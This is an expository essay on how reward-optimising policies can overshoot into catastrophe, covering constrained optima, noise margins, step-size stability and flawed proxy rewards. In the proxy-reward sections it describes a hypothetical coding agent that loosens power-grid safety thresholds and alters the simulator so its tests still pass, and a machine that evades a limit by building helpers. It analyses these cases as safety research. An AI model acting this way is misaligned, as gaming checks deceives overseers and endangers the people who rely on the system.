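# Optimisation near a cliff edge: how a policy that pushes toward a reward optimum can overshoot into a nearby catastrophe

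## What a cliff edge is and how a policy can cross it

In optimisation, a cliff edge is a boundary at which a small further change turns a very good result into a very bad one. An optimiser searches for the highest-scoring option, which is dangerous when that option lies right beside such a boundary. For example, a dial might earn a reward of x at any setting x up to 1, and minus 10 at any setting above 1. The best setting is exactly 1, where even a slight increase drops the reward to minus 10. A setting of 0.6 earns less but leaves plenty of room for error.

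Much of the vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. It is often a neural network, and training changes its behaviour by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network. The return is the total reward over one attempt at a task. In the standard formulation that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives, the aim is to find the optimum, the policy with the highest expected return, where "expected" means averaged over chance. On the dial, a policy is just a choice of x.

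Training usually moves a policy towards the optimum through repeated small updates. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space in which expected reward rises fastest, and the step size is how far one update moves the parameters. REINFORCE is one of the earliest policy gradient methods. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that it estimates the gradient from sampled attempts, and that each update makes actions that led to high returns more probable and actions that led to low returns less probable.

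The slope of the dial's reward gives no warning of the drop, since it is 1 at x = 0.2 and still 1 at x = 0.999. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) works through a case where slopes mislead. The reward is a step, flat on both sides, and the setting varies at random. The average reward changes as the setting nears the step, because more of the variation falls beyond it. But an estimator that averages the local slopes returns exactly zero, because every sample lands on flat ground. The samples also agree perfectly, so nothing looks wrong. An estimator built from the sampled rewards is correct on average. A follow-up, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), adds a statistical test for jumps and switches from slopes to sampled rewards near suspected ones. However, sampled rewards reveal a drop only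 if some sample lands beyond it. That is harmless in a simulator, but on a real dial it means incurring the minus 10.

Designers who know where the edge is can impose a constraint, a limit on some measured cost that the policy must respect while it maximises reward. They can also keep a margin, a deliberate distance between the chosen point and the edge, for instance by aiming at 0.9. A constraint alone does not provide a margin. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that whenever a constraint reduces the maximum achievable reward, every best permitted policy has a cost equal to the limit, so if the limit is set at the edge, the optimum will be there too.

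### Among outcomes and among parameters

Some cliff edges exist in the world itself, where one more unit of speed, dose or harvest makes the result collapse. The physicist J. I. Katz modelled two engineering cases. In one, from *Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design Space* (Katz, 2014), a machine stretches a bar of copper. Metal absorbs energy as it deforms, which is why vehicles contain parts meant to crumple in a crash, and the designer wants as much absorption as possible without a break. In the model, the bar breaks when it has stretched by about 26 per cent, under 2.86 times the force at which it began to deform permanently. Near that point, each extra bit of force stretches the copper more than the last, so a careful observer could see the break coming. Brittle materials, which the dial resembles, give no such warning because their stretch stays proportional to the force until they snap.

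Katz's other case is a spark in a flammable gas. Below a critical temperature, the fuel disperses before much of it burns, and above that temperature nearly all of it burns. Near the threshold, the energy released becomes sensitive to every parameter in the model, and Katz infers that it is also sensitive to influences nobody has thought to list. Small errors about any of these therefore matter more near an edge.

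Other edges lie among the parameters of a network, where one more training update can ruin a working policy. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted return against parameters for 27 standard simulated tasks. In almost every task, they found occasional cliffs along the policy gradient, where the return rises briefly and then drops sharply. Random directions do not seem to contain such cliffs. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) offers the explanation that the gradient, which training follows, tends to lie in directions of high curvature, where the slope changes quickly.

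To see whether this matters, Sullivan and colleagues took 12 snapshots of policies facing a cliff and 12 of policies that were not, and ran a few updates from each. With A2C, a plain policy-gradient method, return fell by 0.3 to 8.5 per cent at the cliffs under all eight combinations of settings, and rose elsewhere under seven of them. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which clips updates that would change the policy too much, never changed return by more than 0.4 per cent, so over those few updates it avoided the falls but also gained almost nothing away from the cliffs. The researchers had raised some settings to make sure that the steps reached the cliff, so the result shows that such falls can happen, but not how often they do in ordinary training.

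Researchers can estimate how near a trained policy is to such an edge. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, repeated an update with many different random batches of data and measured the spread of the resulting returns. On a simulated two-legged walker, the standard deviation was about 799 under ordinary PPO and 196 under a variant that penalises heavy tails in the predicted returns. On another task, the variant increased it from 265 to 413. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) uses a more direct measure, the size of perturbation at which a given share of 64 altered copies of a policy can no longer do the task. Policies from evolution strategies, which learn by trying out varied copies, tolerated perturbations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies did, depending on the share chosen. However, random perturbation is a lenient test if cliffs lie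 mainly along the gradient.

The two kinds of edge can coincide. *Shaping in Practice* (2017) mapped the reward of a real hopping robot over two policy parameters and found a peak near a cliff, where the reward falls from high to zero. Beyond the cliff, the robot tends to crash violently and damage its hardware. The measured reward there is zero, the same as in the flat region around the peak, because it doesn't account for the damage.

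### Three routes across

A policy may aim at the right point and miss because of execution noise, the random difference between what it aims at and what happens. If a policy aims for exactly 1 on the dial and noise moves the setting up as often as down, the dial ends above 1 half the time. Cliff walking, a classic exercise in which the shortest path runs beside a cliff, has the same structure.

Operations researchers use the term "implementation uncertainty" when a chosen solution may not be carried out exactly. *A Largest Empty Hypersphere Metaheuristic for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty* (Hughes, Goerigk and Wright, 2018) illustrates this with a function of two settings, where lower values are better. If the settings are carried out exactly, the best value is −20.8, at the point (2.8, 4.0). If the point may slip by up to half a unit, the choice with the best worst case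 moves to (−0.18, 0.29), where the value can reach about 4.3. A small retreat from the optimum is therefore not always enough, because the safest point may be in a different region. The difference between the two values, about 25, is the "price of robustness". It compares the best result without slips to the worst result with them, so it tends to overstate how much performance is lost on average by being cautious.

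An update can also be too large. A policy at 0.95 that moves by 0.1 in the right direction lands at 1.05, past the edge, even if its objective is correct and its execution is perfect. Smaller steps prevent this overshoot but not execution errors after training.

The last way a policy can cross the edge is through its objective. The true reward measures what the designers want, but the system trains on a proxy reward that only approximates it. Suppose the proxy reward equals the dial setting, x, over the dial's whole range. Then 1.5 scores better than 1, and the proxy's optimum is the dial's maximum setting. Alignment researchers call this pull towards extreme solutions edge instantiation. More optimisation pressure makes the problem worse because it concentrates the policy more strongly on the highest-scoring options.

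*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two trains and two switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 (depending on the train) to a delay in which one train turns needlessly, and 0 to the crash that happens if both turn. Changing one switch can therefore turn a delay into a crash. A proxy can assign the same values to the first three states but 1.0 to the crash. This proxy passes any test that allows it to differ from people's values on a quarter of the states, but an agent that maximises it will crash the trains.

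*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a more realistic hypothetical case, in which a coding agent maintains the software of a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces outages and raises the proxy reward, but it also uses up the safety margin and moves the grid closer to a large blackout.

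When noise or a long step carries a policy over the edge, an accurate reward drops, which gives the optimiser evidence of the fall, though perhaps too late. A flawed proxy may keep rising even after the policy has crossed. Proxies may also be especially likely to fail near edges. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes learned reward signals as highly unreliable in regions that the training data barely covers, and training data drawn from normal operation contains few crashes.

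Crossing the edge differs from ordinary underperformance. A policy stuck at 0.6 has learned too little, and further training should help, whereas a policy that crosses the edge has usually learned a good deal first. Marklund and colleagues make the same point about the grid, where an agent that took random actions could hardly get a code change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. Reward hacking, in which a system raises its proxy score in ways the designers did not intend, does not always lead to catastrophe either. Marklund and colleagues note that most published examples are benign and that designers can typically amend the reward once they have seen the problem. The danger depends on how steeply true reward falls after it diverges from the proxy, because a gentle decline gives somebody time to notice.

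### What counts as a catastrophe

Researchers often measure performance against the best achievable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that this comparison cannot distinguish a disappointing system from a ruinous one. A policy that leaves the dial at 0.9 falls short of the best but may still have improved on the previous state. They also reject the worst achievable result as a benchmark, because it describes a capable agent that is trying to do harm. The usual worry is an agent that does harm while pursuing something else, as people harm animals when they clear a rainforest.

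They propose two other reference values. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent and life goes on as it would have. Anything below it is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase is below it too, so the definition needs a scale. The orthogonal value provides one. It is the expected return of a sequence of states that has no connection with what people want: formally, a random sequence, independent of the true reward, whose distribution has the shortest description as a computer program. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, when

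V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅

where V∅ is the baseline value and V⊥ the orthogonal value. At η = 1 the agent has undone everything that made the present state and its likely future better than an arbitrary one.

The numerical example is a 48-by-48 grid with one favoured square and one bad square. People have already brought the state fairly close to the favoured square and keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvement still to come. The orthogonal value is 0. A return of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic, while a return of 8 is a benefit even if the best policy could have earned 9.

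A drop from 7.8 to 0 on a bare grid hardly seems catastrophic, so Marklund and colleagues use an example from the computer game Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city. Very short programs can describe a world of random blocks or a world of empty air, and neither world contains the city. The worst outcome for the designer, a city of buildings shaped like spiders, would need a longer program, so the orthogonal value stays well above the worst case. The argument is informal. One can invent a programming language in which the perfect city has the shortest description, though Marklund and colleagues reasonably treat such languages as pathological.

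If people had left the dial at 0.5 and it turns as far as 2, the definition's baseline value is 0.5. A setting picked uniformly at random, which can stand in for the orthogonal trajectory, earns −4.75 on average. A policy that earns 1 when it stays on the safe side of the edge and −10 when it goes over becomes harmful if it goes over more than about 4.5 per cent of the time, and 0.5-catastrophic at about 28 per cent. Because the definition averages over possible outcomes, a policy with a 1 per cent chance of going over counts as beneficial. Averaging is a sensible way to judge a design, but where going over is irreversible, one would also want to call a single outcome a catastrophe if it lies far below the baseline, however unlikely it was beforehand.

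Cross and colleagues use the term η-catastrophic differently, for a proxy that brings expected human value down to a fixed level η or lower as optimising power grows without limit. Their definition can be applied without working out what would have happened without the agent. But a fixed level cannot show whether people have lost anything, because a railway with a value of 0.4 may have fallen disastrously from 0.9 or may always have run at 0.4.

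### What the evidence has to settle

The dial example assumes that the best region touches a terrible one, and how often that happens in practice is an empirical question. *Surrogate-Based Optimization Techniques for Process Systems Engineering* (2024) states that every chemical process in practice runs at the limit of at least one constraint, because competition pushes it there. Katz observes that optimising a design under limited resources tends to use up its margin. These are experts' general judgements, and they support the idea that optima lie at limits. They are weaker evidence that optima lie near cliffs, because engineers may have set the limit well short of the point where anything breaks.

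We also need to show that optimisers near an edge go over it, and whether there is any sign of the edge while they are still improving. A2C and PPO behaved differently at the same cliffs, so the shape of the landscape alone does not determine what an optimiser does there.

Staying back from the edge gives up some reward. On the dial, a margin of 0.1 gives up 0.1 of reward and guards against a loss of 11, so it is well worth keeping. In Hughes and colleagues' two-setting example, the safe choice lay in a different region and gave up far more reward. A designer who does not know where the edge is must choose a margin without knowing how much reward it gives up or how large a loss it guards against.

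## Calculations with a correct reward: boundaries, noise and step size

If the designers have the reward right and know where the edge is, they can calculate where the best policy lies, how far back from the edge a noisy policy should aim, and how large an update can be before training becomes unstable. These calculations already assume a correct reward, so a better measure of what people want would not remove the dangers they reveal.

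### Why the best permitted policy uses the whole budget

The boundary theorem in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies to tasks where each step brings a reward and a cost, later steps count for less, and the designers cap the expected total cost. If at least one policy stays within the cap, but none of the policies with the highest reward overall does, then every policy that earns the most reward within the cap has an expected cost exactly equal to it.

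The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with the same discount for later steps. A policy's expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. Any blend of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy. Blending 90 per cent of one policy's occupancy measure with 10 per cent of another's therefore gives a policy whose expected reward and cost are blended in the same proportions.

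Now suppose, for contradiction, that a best permitted policy P costs less than the cap. Let Q be a policy with the highest reward when the cap is ignored. Q must earn more than P, since otherwise P would be a best policy overall that respects the cap, and the theorem assumes there is none. Blend a small share λ of Q into P:

reward of the blend = (1 − λ) × reward of P + λ × reward of Q

This is more than P earns. The blend also costs more than P, because Q costs more than the cap and P costs less. It stays within the cap as long as λ is no larger than (cap − cost of P) / (cost of Q − cost of P), which is above zero. So a permitted policy earns more than P, and P is not the best permitted policy.

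For example, suppose a machine can work slowly, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, or fast, for a reward of 3 and a cost of 10. The budget allows an average cost of up to 2. Working fast 10 per cent of the time earns an average reward of 1.2 at an average cost of 1, which leaves half the budget unused. Working fast 20 per cent of the time uses the whole budget and earns 1.4, the highest average reward any permitted policy can achieve.

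The best policy here has to randomise. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes that this can happen whenever there are constraints. The classical result is that an optimal mix needs at most one more deterministic policy than there are constraints, so a single budget requires at most two. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that, for long-run averages, the agent only needs to choose one of these policies at random at the start and then follow it permanently.

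That way of mixing would be alarming if exceeding the budget were catastrophic. A machine that draws once at the start incurs a cost of either 0 or 10 at every step, so one machine in five runs at five times the budget. If it draws afresh at each step, its average cost over 100 steps will be near 2, but will still exceed 2 in about 44 per cent of runs. A cap on expected cost therefore protects much better against harm that depends on the average than against harm that a single bad run can do.

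The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that any stationary policy, meaning one whose rule does not change over time, can be chosen. If the machine could only run always slow or always fast, the best permitted choice would be always slow, at a cost of 0, well inside the cap. The paper therefore extends the result to neural networks only where the network can match the best constrained reward. Even then, the result locates the optimum but does not show that training will find it.

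The theorem also does not show that anything bad lies beyond the cap. In the example, raising the budget from 2 to 3 raises the best reward from 1.4 to 1.6. A limit is a cliff edge only if the true reward collapses beyond it, whereas the theorem requires a higher reward somewhere beyond the limit. On the dial, the true reward peaks at exactly 1, so a cap of 1 already permits the best setting and the theorem does not apply. It does apply to the proxy reward that keeps rising with x. In that case the cap is the only protection, and a slightly low estimate of the cost will take the policy over the edge.

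In this setting, each unit of budget the designers hold back as a margin lowers the best reward by 0.2, so a budget of 1.5 would bring it down from 1.4 to 1.3. More generally, the same paper shows that a policy can gain reward by using spare budget if the reward gradient and the cost gradient point in broadly the same direction, and it uses this result to build an algorithm that steers towards the cap. When the two gradients are at right angles, a small margin barely lowers the reward.

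### How far back a noisy policy should aim

Now let the dial's setting vary randomly around the policy's aim. The noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation s. The policy aims at 1 − m, where m is the margin, and the reward beyond the edge is −C. It is convenient to measure the margin in standard deviations, a = m/s. Write Φ(a) for the chance that the noise stays below a standard deviations, and φ(a) for the height of the bell curve at that point. The expected reward is

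(1 − m) Φ(a) − s φ(a) − C (1 − Φ(a))

The first term is the aim multiplied by the chance of staying safe. The second is a small correction, because safe attempts land slightly below the aim on average. The third is the expected loss from going over the edge.

To find the best margin, consider moving the aim back by a tiny amount. Every attempt that stays safe then earns a little less, which costs Φ(a) per unit of movement. Some attempts that would just have gone over now stay on the safe side, and each of these earns about 1 rather than −C, which gains (1 + C) φ(a)/s per unit. At the best margin the two rates are equal:

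Φ(a) / φ(a) = (1 + C) / s

With s = 0.05 and C = 10, the right-hand side is 220 and the solution is a ≈ 2.99, so the best margin is about 0.15. The table gives the expected reward for several aims.

| Aim | Margin in standard deviations | Chance of going over | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 50% | −4.52 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 16% | −0.80 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 0.13% | 0.835 |
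| 0.80 | 4 | 0.003% | 0.80 |

Too little margin reduces the expected reward more than too much. Aiming 0.05 too low reduces it by less than 0.04, while aiming 0.05 too high reduces it by almost 0.19, and aiming 0.1 too high makes it negative. A designer who is unsure of the noise should therefore lean towards too much margin. Even with the best margin, though, the expected reward is 0.165 short of 1, and nearly all of that shortfall comes from aiming low.

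When the loss is large, Φ(a) is close to 1, and the formula simplifies to

a ≈ √(2 ln[(1 + C) / (s√(2π))])

The loss affects the margin through the square root of a logarithm, so its effect is small. With s = 0.05, raising C from 10 to a million raises the best margin only from 0.15 to 0.28. The noise has a much larger effect, because m equals a times s and a changes slowly. With C = 10, a tenfold increase in s from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the margin nearly eightfold, from 0.035 to 0.275.

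This means that if the noise is normal, nobody needs a precise figure for how bad a catastrophe would be. But this result depends on how quickly the tails of the normal distribution thin out. Under heavy-tailed noise, very large errors are still rare but much more common. The optimality condition keeps the same form, with the new distribution's cumulative probability and density replacing Φ and φ. The next table compares normal noise with a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, scaled to the same standard deviation of 0.05.

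| Loss beyond the edge (C) | Best margin, normal noise | Best margin, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

Making the loss ten times larger adds about 0.03 to the margin under normal noise but multiplies the margin by about 1.8 under the heavy-tailed noise. A designer who faced a loss of 1,000 and wrongly assumed normal noise would keep a margin of 0.21 and expect a reward of 0.78, but would average about −1.8. The mistake would be hard to spot in advance because the two distributions differ most in events that occur less than once in a hundred attempts.

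The margin formula predates work on cliffs in reinforcement learning. *Factors Affecting the Choice of Target for a Process* (Misiorek and Barnett, 1995) revisits a 1977 model by Hunter and Kartha, in which a manufacturer chooses the average amount to put in a container. A container that holds less than the stated amount sells at a lower price, and any excess product is given away. The mathematics is the same as in the dial example, except that the edge lies below the aim. In the worked example, the stated amount is 1, an underfilled container loses half its value of 67, and each unit of overfilling costs 55.

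The best margin in that example rises from 0.03 at a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.18 at about 0.2, then falls to 0.02 at 0.47. With that much noise, avoiding every underfilled container would mean giving away more product than the containers are worth, so the manufacturer does better to sell many underfilled containers cheaply. The dial's formula also has a turning point, but with C = 10 it comes at a standard deviation of almost 4, several times the width of the useful range. The margin therefore falls when losses are modest and the process is very noisy, whereas a catastrophe is usually a large loss that one cannot accept half the time.

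Misiorek and Barnett also studied a version in which the manufacturer can top up slightly underfilled containers but cannot sell badly underfilled ones. Even with the best target at each level of variability, expected profit per container fell from about 41 to about 30 as the standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 0.75. They concluded that if a process becomes more variable, reducing the variability is worth more than adjusting the target. The dial example supports this, because no aim can raise the expected reward above 0.835 when the noise is 0.05, but halving the noise to 0.025 raises that maximum to about 0.91.

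All of this requires an estimate of s, which can be hard to obtain. In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) asked 120 people to make quick eye movements to a bar. Landing on one half earned points and landing on the other lost them. Both the reward and the penalty grew towards the middle, and the penalty was twice the reward, so the best place to look was just beside the worst. How close to the middle each person should aim depended on how accurately their eyes landed. The researchers could not measure that accuracy exactly, because the spread of a person's landing points mixes unintended error with deliberate changes of aim, so they calculated a range of best aims for each person instead of a single point.

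Some participants learned where their eyes had landed and others learned their score, either after each movement or as a summary of the last 30. Those who received a score after every movement did best and came closest to the ideal aim, even though a summary shows the noise more directly. Participants could learn from 300 scored attempts because each penalty cost them a fraction of a cent, but nobody gets that many attempts where crossing the boundary once is ruinous.

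### What noise does to the slope

On the bare dial, the slope of the reward is 1 right up to the edge. With noise, some attempts fall before the aim reaches the edge, and an optimiser that uses the average reward at each aim takes these falls into account. The slope of the average reward is Φ(a) − (1 + C) φ(a)/s. With s = 0.05 and C = 10, it is 0.97 at an aim of 0.80, 0.02 at 0.85, about −11 at 0.90 and about −52 at 0.95. The negative slope therefore pushes the optimiser back while most attempts are still safe. Natural selection averages over noise in the same way when offspring vary around an inherited trait.

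In practice, an optimiser must estimate this slope from a limited number of attempts. At an aim of 0.85, about one attempt in 740 goes over the edge, so 87 per cent of batches of 100 attempts contain no falls. A batch with no falls suggests that the policy should keep raising its aim. Even at 0.90, well past the best aim, one batch in ten has no falls. The slope is correct on average, but that average combines many small pushes towards a higher aim with a few large pushes towards a lower one.

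*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* calls this pattern empirical bias. Its simplest example is a quantity that is usually 0 and occasionally very large, such as 1,000 once in a thousand draws. The true average is then 1, but most samples contain only zeros, so their averages are identical and wrong, like the slopes beside a step.

The same paper uses a simulated task to show what can follow. A ball strikes a pivoting bar and transfers more momentum the further out it strikes, but too far out it misses the bar and lands in a region of high cost. An optimiser that averaged the local slopes went over the edge and could not recover. Another, which used the sampled outcomes themselves, settled at a safe point short of the edge because some of its samples had missed the bar. Both optimisers worked with the same noise, so noise alone does not keep a policy away from the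 edge. The optimiser also needs an estimate that takes the misses into account.

It is less clear how often this decides the result in larger tasks. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* found that a method that controlled the random scatter of its estimates performed strongly on standard simulated robotics tasks without looking for jumps, so missed jumps seem to have mattered little there. But those tasks were not designed to put the best policy beside a jump, so the result is stronger evidence about typical robot control than about cases where the optimum is next to a cliff.

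Noise can come from the policy as well as from the world. Many policies choose actions at random around a mean to explore, and training often adjusts the amount of randomness along with the mean. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) showed in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* that, for normally distributed noise, the averaged reward obeys the heat equation, with the mean action as position and the variance of the noise as time. More noise therefore smooths the reward, just as heat spreading over time evens out hot and cold spots. Too little noise leaves a jagged landscape jagged, and too much can erase the optimum. In a task where a simulated robot had to stand, training failed at both extremes.

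Under the heat equation, a hot spot can only cool as heat spreads, so any peak in the averaged reward has a higher point nearby with slightly less noise, unless the reward there is completely flat. Wang and colleagues conclude that if training also adjusts the noise and converges to a strict local maximum, the resulting policy has no noise.

On the dial, this shrinks the margin during training. If the only noise in training is the policy's own exploration, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best expected reward is 0.69 at a margin of 0.275. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it is 0.96 at a margin of 0.035. Each reduction in noise raises the best expected reward and moves the optimal aim closer to the edge. If the policy that aims at 0.965 is then deployed with execution noise of 0.05, its expected reward is about −1.7. Execution noise that is present during training does not cause this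 problem, because the policy cannot learn to reduce it. A policy trained in a simulator therefore learns only the margin that is optimal for the simulator's noise.

### How large a step the landscape tolerates

A policy that follows the slope of the bare dial with exact updates will also cross the edge. Each update moves x by the step size times the slope, which is 1 everywhere before the edge, so x rises at a constant rate. A smaller step size delays the crossing and reduces the overshoot, but the policy still crosses unless the steps shrink during training or training stops first. Past the edge, the reward is flat at −10 and the slope is zero, so further updates don't move the policy.

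Most theory about step size concerns smoother landscapes. Researchers usually describe them in terms of a loss, a score that training tries to reduce, so that a peak of reward becomes the bottom of a valley. In a simple bowl with curvature k, the slope at distance x from the bottom is kx, so an update with step size h moves x to

(1 − h k) x

If h k is below 1, x moves closer to the bottom and stays on the same side of it. If h k is between 1 and 2, x jumps to the other side but lands closer to the bottom. If h k is above 2, x lands further away each time. Training is therefore stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by the curvature.

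*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a curvature of 20, for which the step size limit is 0.1. With a step size of 0.09, each update multiplies the distance from the optimum by −0.8, so a policy that starts at 1 moves to −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51, and continues towards 0. With a step size of 0.11, each update multiplies the distance by −1.2, so the policy moves to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, and reaches 6.2 after ten updates. The bowl in this example also has a second direction, with a curvature of 1, in which the larger step converges. A network has a vast number of directions, and the most sharply curved one sets the limit.

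A stable step size can still carry the policy over a cliff beyond the bottom of the bowl. Suppose the drop begins at −0.5. With a stable step size of 0.09, the first update lands at −0.8, past the edge. To avoid passing the bottom at all, the step size must be at most 1 divided by the curvature, which is 0.05 here, so the largest safe step near an edge may be half the largest stable one.

The formula also depends on the reward being curved. Without noise, the dial's reward is a straight line up to the edge, so its curvature there is zero and the formula sets no limit on the step size. Averaging over noise rounds off the corner. With s = 0.05 and C = 10, the averaged reward has a curvature of about 60 at its peak, which gives a stability limit of about 0.033. With s = 0.01, the curvature is about 350 and the limit is 0.006. As a policy becomes less noisy, its best aim moves closer to the edge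 and the largest stable step shrinks, so a step size that was safe early in training may be too large later.

Going past the stability limit does not always lead to a fall. With s = 0.05 and a step size of 0.05, an aim that follows the exact slope of the averaged dial never settles, but keeps jumping between roughly 0.79 and 0.87. The slope steepens so fast towards the edge that it pushes back any aim that goes too high, and the expected reward stays close to its best value throughout. The bowl formula predicts ever-growing swings because it assumes the same curvature everywhere.

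Neural networks behave in a broadly similar way. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with exact gradients, using the whole training set for each update, and tracked the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. It tended to rise until it reached 2 divided by the step size. The parameters then began to swing back and forth with growing amplitude, and the loss jumped, as the bowl formula predicts. But the curvature then hovered at or just above this limit, and the loss kept falling over longer periods despite many short rises. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

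Two of their tests suggest that the step size was limiting the curvature. When they cut the step size after a network had reached the limit, the curvature immediately rose again until it reached the new, higher limit. When they trained an image classifier with nearly infinitesimal steps, its curvature rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200. Ordinary training thus moves towards its own stability limit, much as the best constrained policy moves to the edge of its budget. Training could stay below the limit, but it was slower. In one comparison, it took 3,700 updates with a step size small enough to stay stable throughout, against 1,000 with a larger one.

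*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the limit of 2 divided by the step size from a function of pairs of successive parameter settings, instead of following training step by step. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the curvature rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective step size leaves it room to grow. The rise is therefore common in training but not universal.

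Language models show the same tendency at a larger scale. Calculating the curvature takes a lot of computation for large models, so Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, instead search for the smallest step in the direction of the next update that would raise the loss. They first double or halve the step, then narrow the interval. The search takes five or six evaluations of the loss. They applied this method to saved versions of OLMo-2, a family of openly released language models, and found that curvature rose through training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

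Their method directly measures how much room an update has, but only along one direction and only for the chosen loss. Kalra and colleagues also used it to measure how far a fine-tuning step can go before it raises the loss on the model's original training data. Steps beyond that limit improved results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were better when steps stayed within it. Whether exceeding the limit does harm therefore depends on which ability one cares about.

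Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 saved points from over 100 training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each point they replaced the real loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at various multiples of the actual step size. They had to correct for directions in which the loss curves downwards, because the simulation diverges along them at any step size even though real training stays stable. After that correction, the simulated parameters often stayed bounded at the actual step size but diverged at a slightly larger one. Real training remained stable at the larger step size too.

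Language-model training moved away from this limit when the step size fell far enough late in training, and stayed away from it when each update used too small a batch of text. Exceeding the limit was sometimes harmful. In runs with a peak step size of 0.04, the actual step averaged about ten times the estimated limit, and the models ended with a higher loss than those trained with more moderate steps.

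A network can spend most of its training at the edge of stability and still improve, so the edge of stability is not in itself a cliff edge. These experiments also used fixed training data, so a bad update did not affect the next batch. In reinforcement learning, a policy gathers its own data, and one that has just become much worse will gather worse data to learn from. Swings that image classifiers and language models recover from could therefore do more damage to a policy, especially if they are large enough to carry it over a real cliff edge.

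## Arguments and proofs about flawed rewards

When the reward is flawed, its optimum may lie beyond the cliff edge, in which case steadier execution and smaller steps only help the policy reach the catastrophe. The main informal argument for expecting this is edge instantiation, the tendency of optimisation to favour extreme solutions, which may no longer resemble anything people had in mind.

If a score keeps rising in some direction, the best option must lie on a boundary, because a small move in that direction would improve any option that has room to move. Choosing an extreme option is often harmless, as with the shortest route between two towns. It causes harm only if the true reward is low where the score is highest.

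The usual illustration is a machine that has to fill a cauldron. Its owner imagines four buckets of water, but the score counts all the water connected to the water in the cauldron, so flooding the workshop scores higher. The owner could forbid the machine to move more than 50 kilograms, but it could build other machines to move the water. The owner could instead give a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for less, so that extra water adds nothing to the score. But the probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1. If a fleet of helpers that keep refilling it would raise that probability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, building the fleet has the higher expected score. The owner could also accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Four buckets would be acceptable, but so would a flood. If any part of the planning process ranks the acceptable plans by something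 else, such as how little disk space they need, a flood may rank first.

Each patch rules out one extreme, but the machine still ranks the remaining options, so its choice moves to another extreme, usually one the owner did not foresee. A more capable machine can also reach more options, so a patch that works on a weak machine may fail on a strong one. But a few failed patches in a thought experiment don't show that every patch must fail, or how bad the next extreme will be.

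### Leaving out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved part of this argument for a model in which the state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible level. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. People want more of every attribute, so the true reward rises with each one, but the proxy reward counts only some of them.

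Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles at a single state, every attribute the proxy reward doesn't count is at its lowest level there. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy does count. That would increase the proxy reward, so optimisation would not have settled.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of these four attributes, and a cap of 100 on the sum of their squares represents users' limited attention. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 3 and the other two at about 6.4, and the attributes within each pair stay equal. As the proxy increases, the true reward rises from 18.8 to 20, when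 all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 16 when the counted attributes reach 7 and the others 1, and to 14.1 when the others reach 0. This last step raises the proxy by 1 per cent but lowers the true reward by 12 per cent, because giving up the last unit of diversity and well-being frees very little attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the true reward ended below its starting value whichever two attributes the proxy counted.

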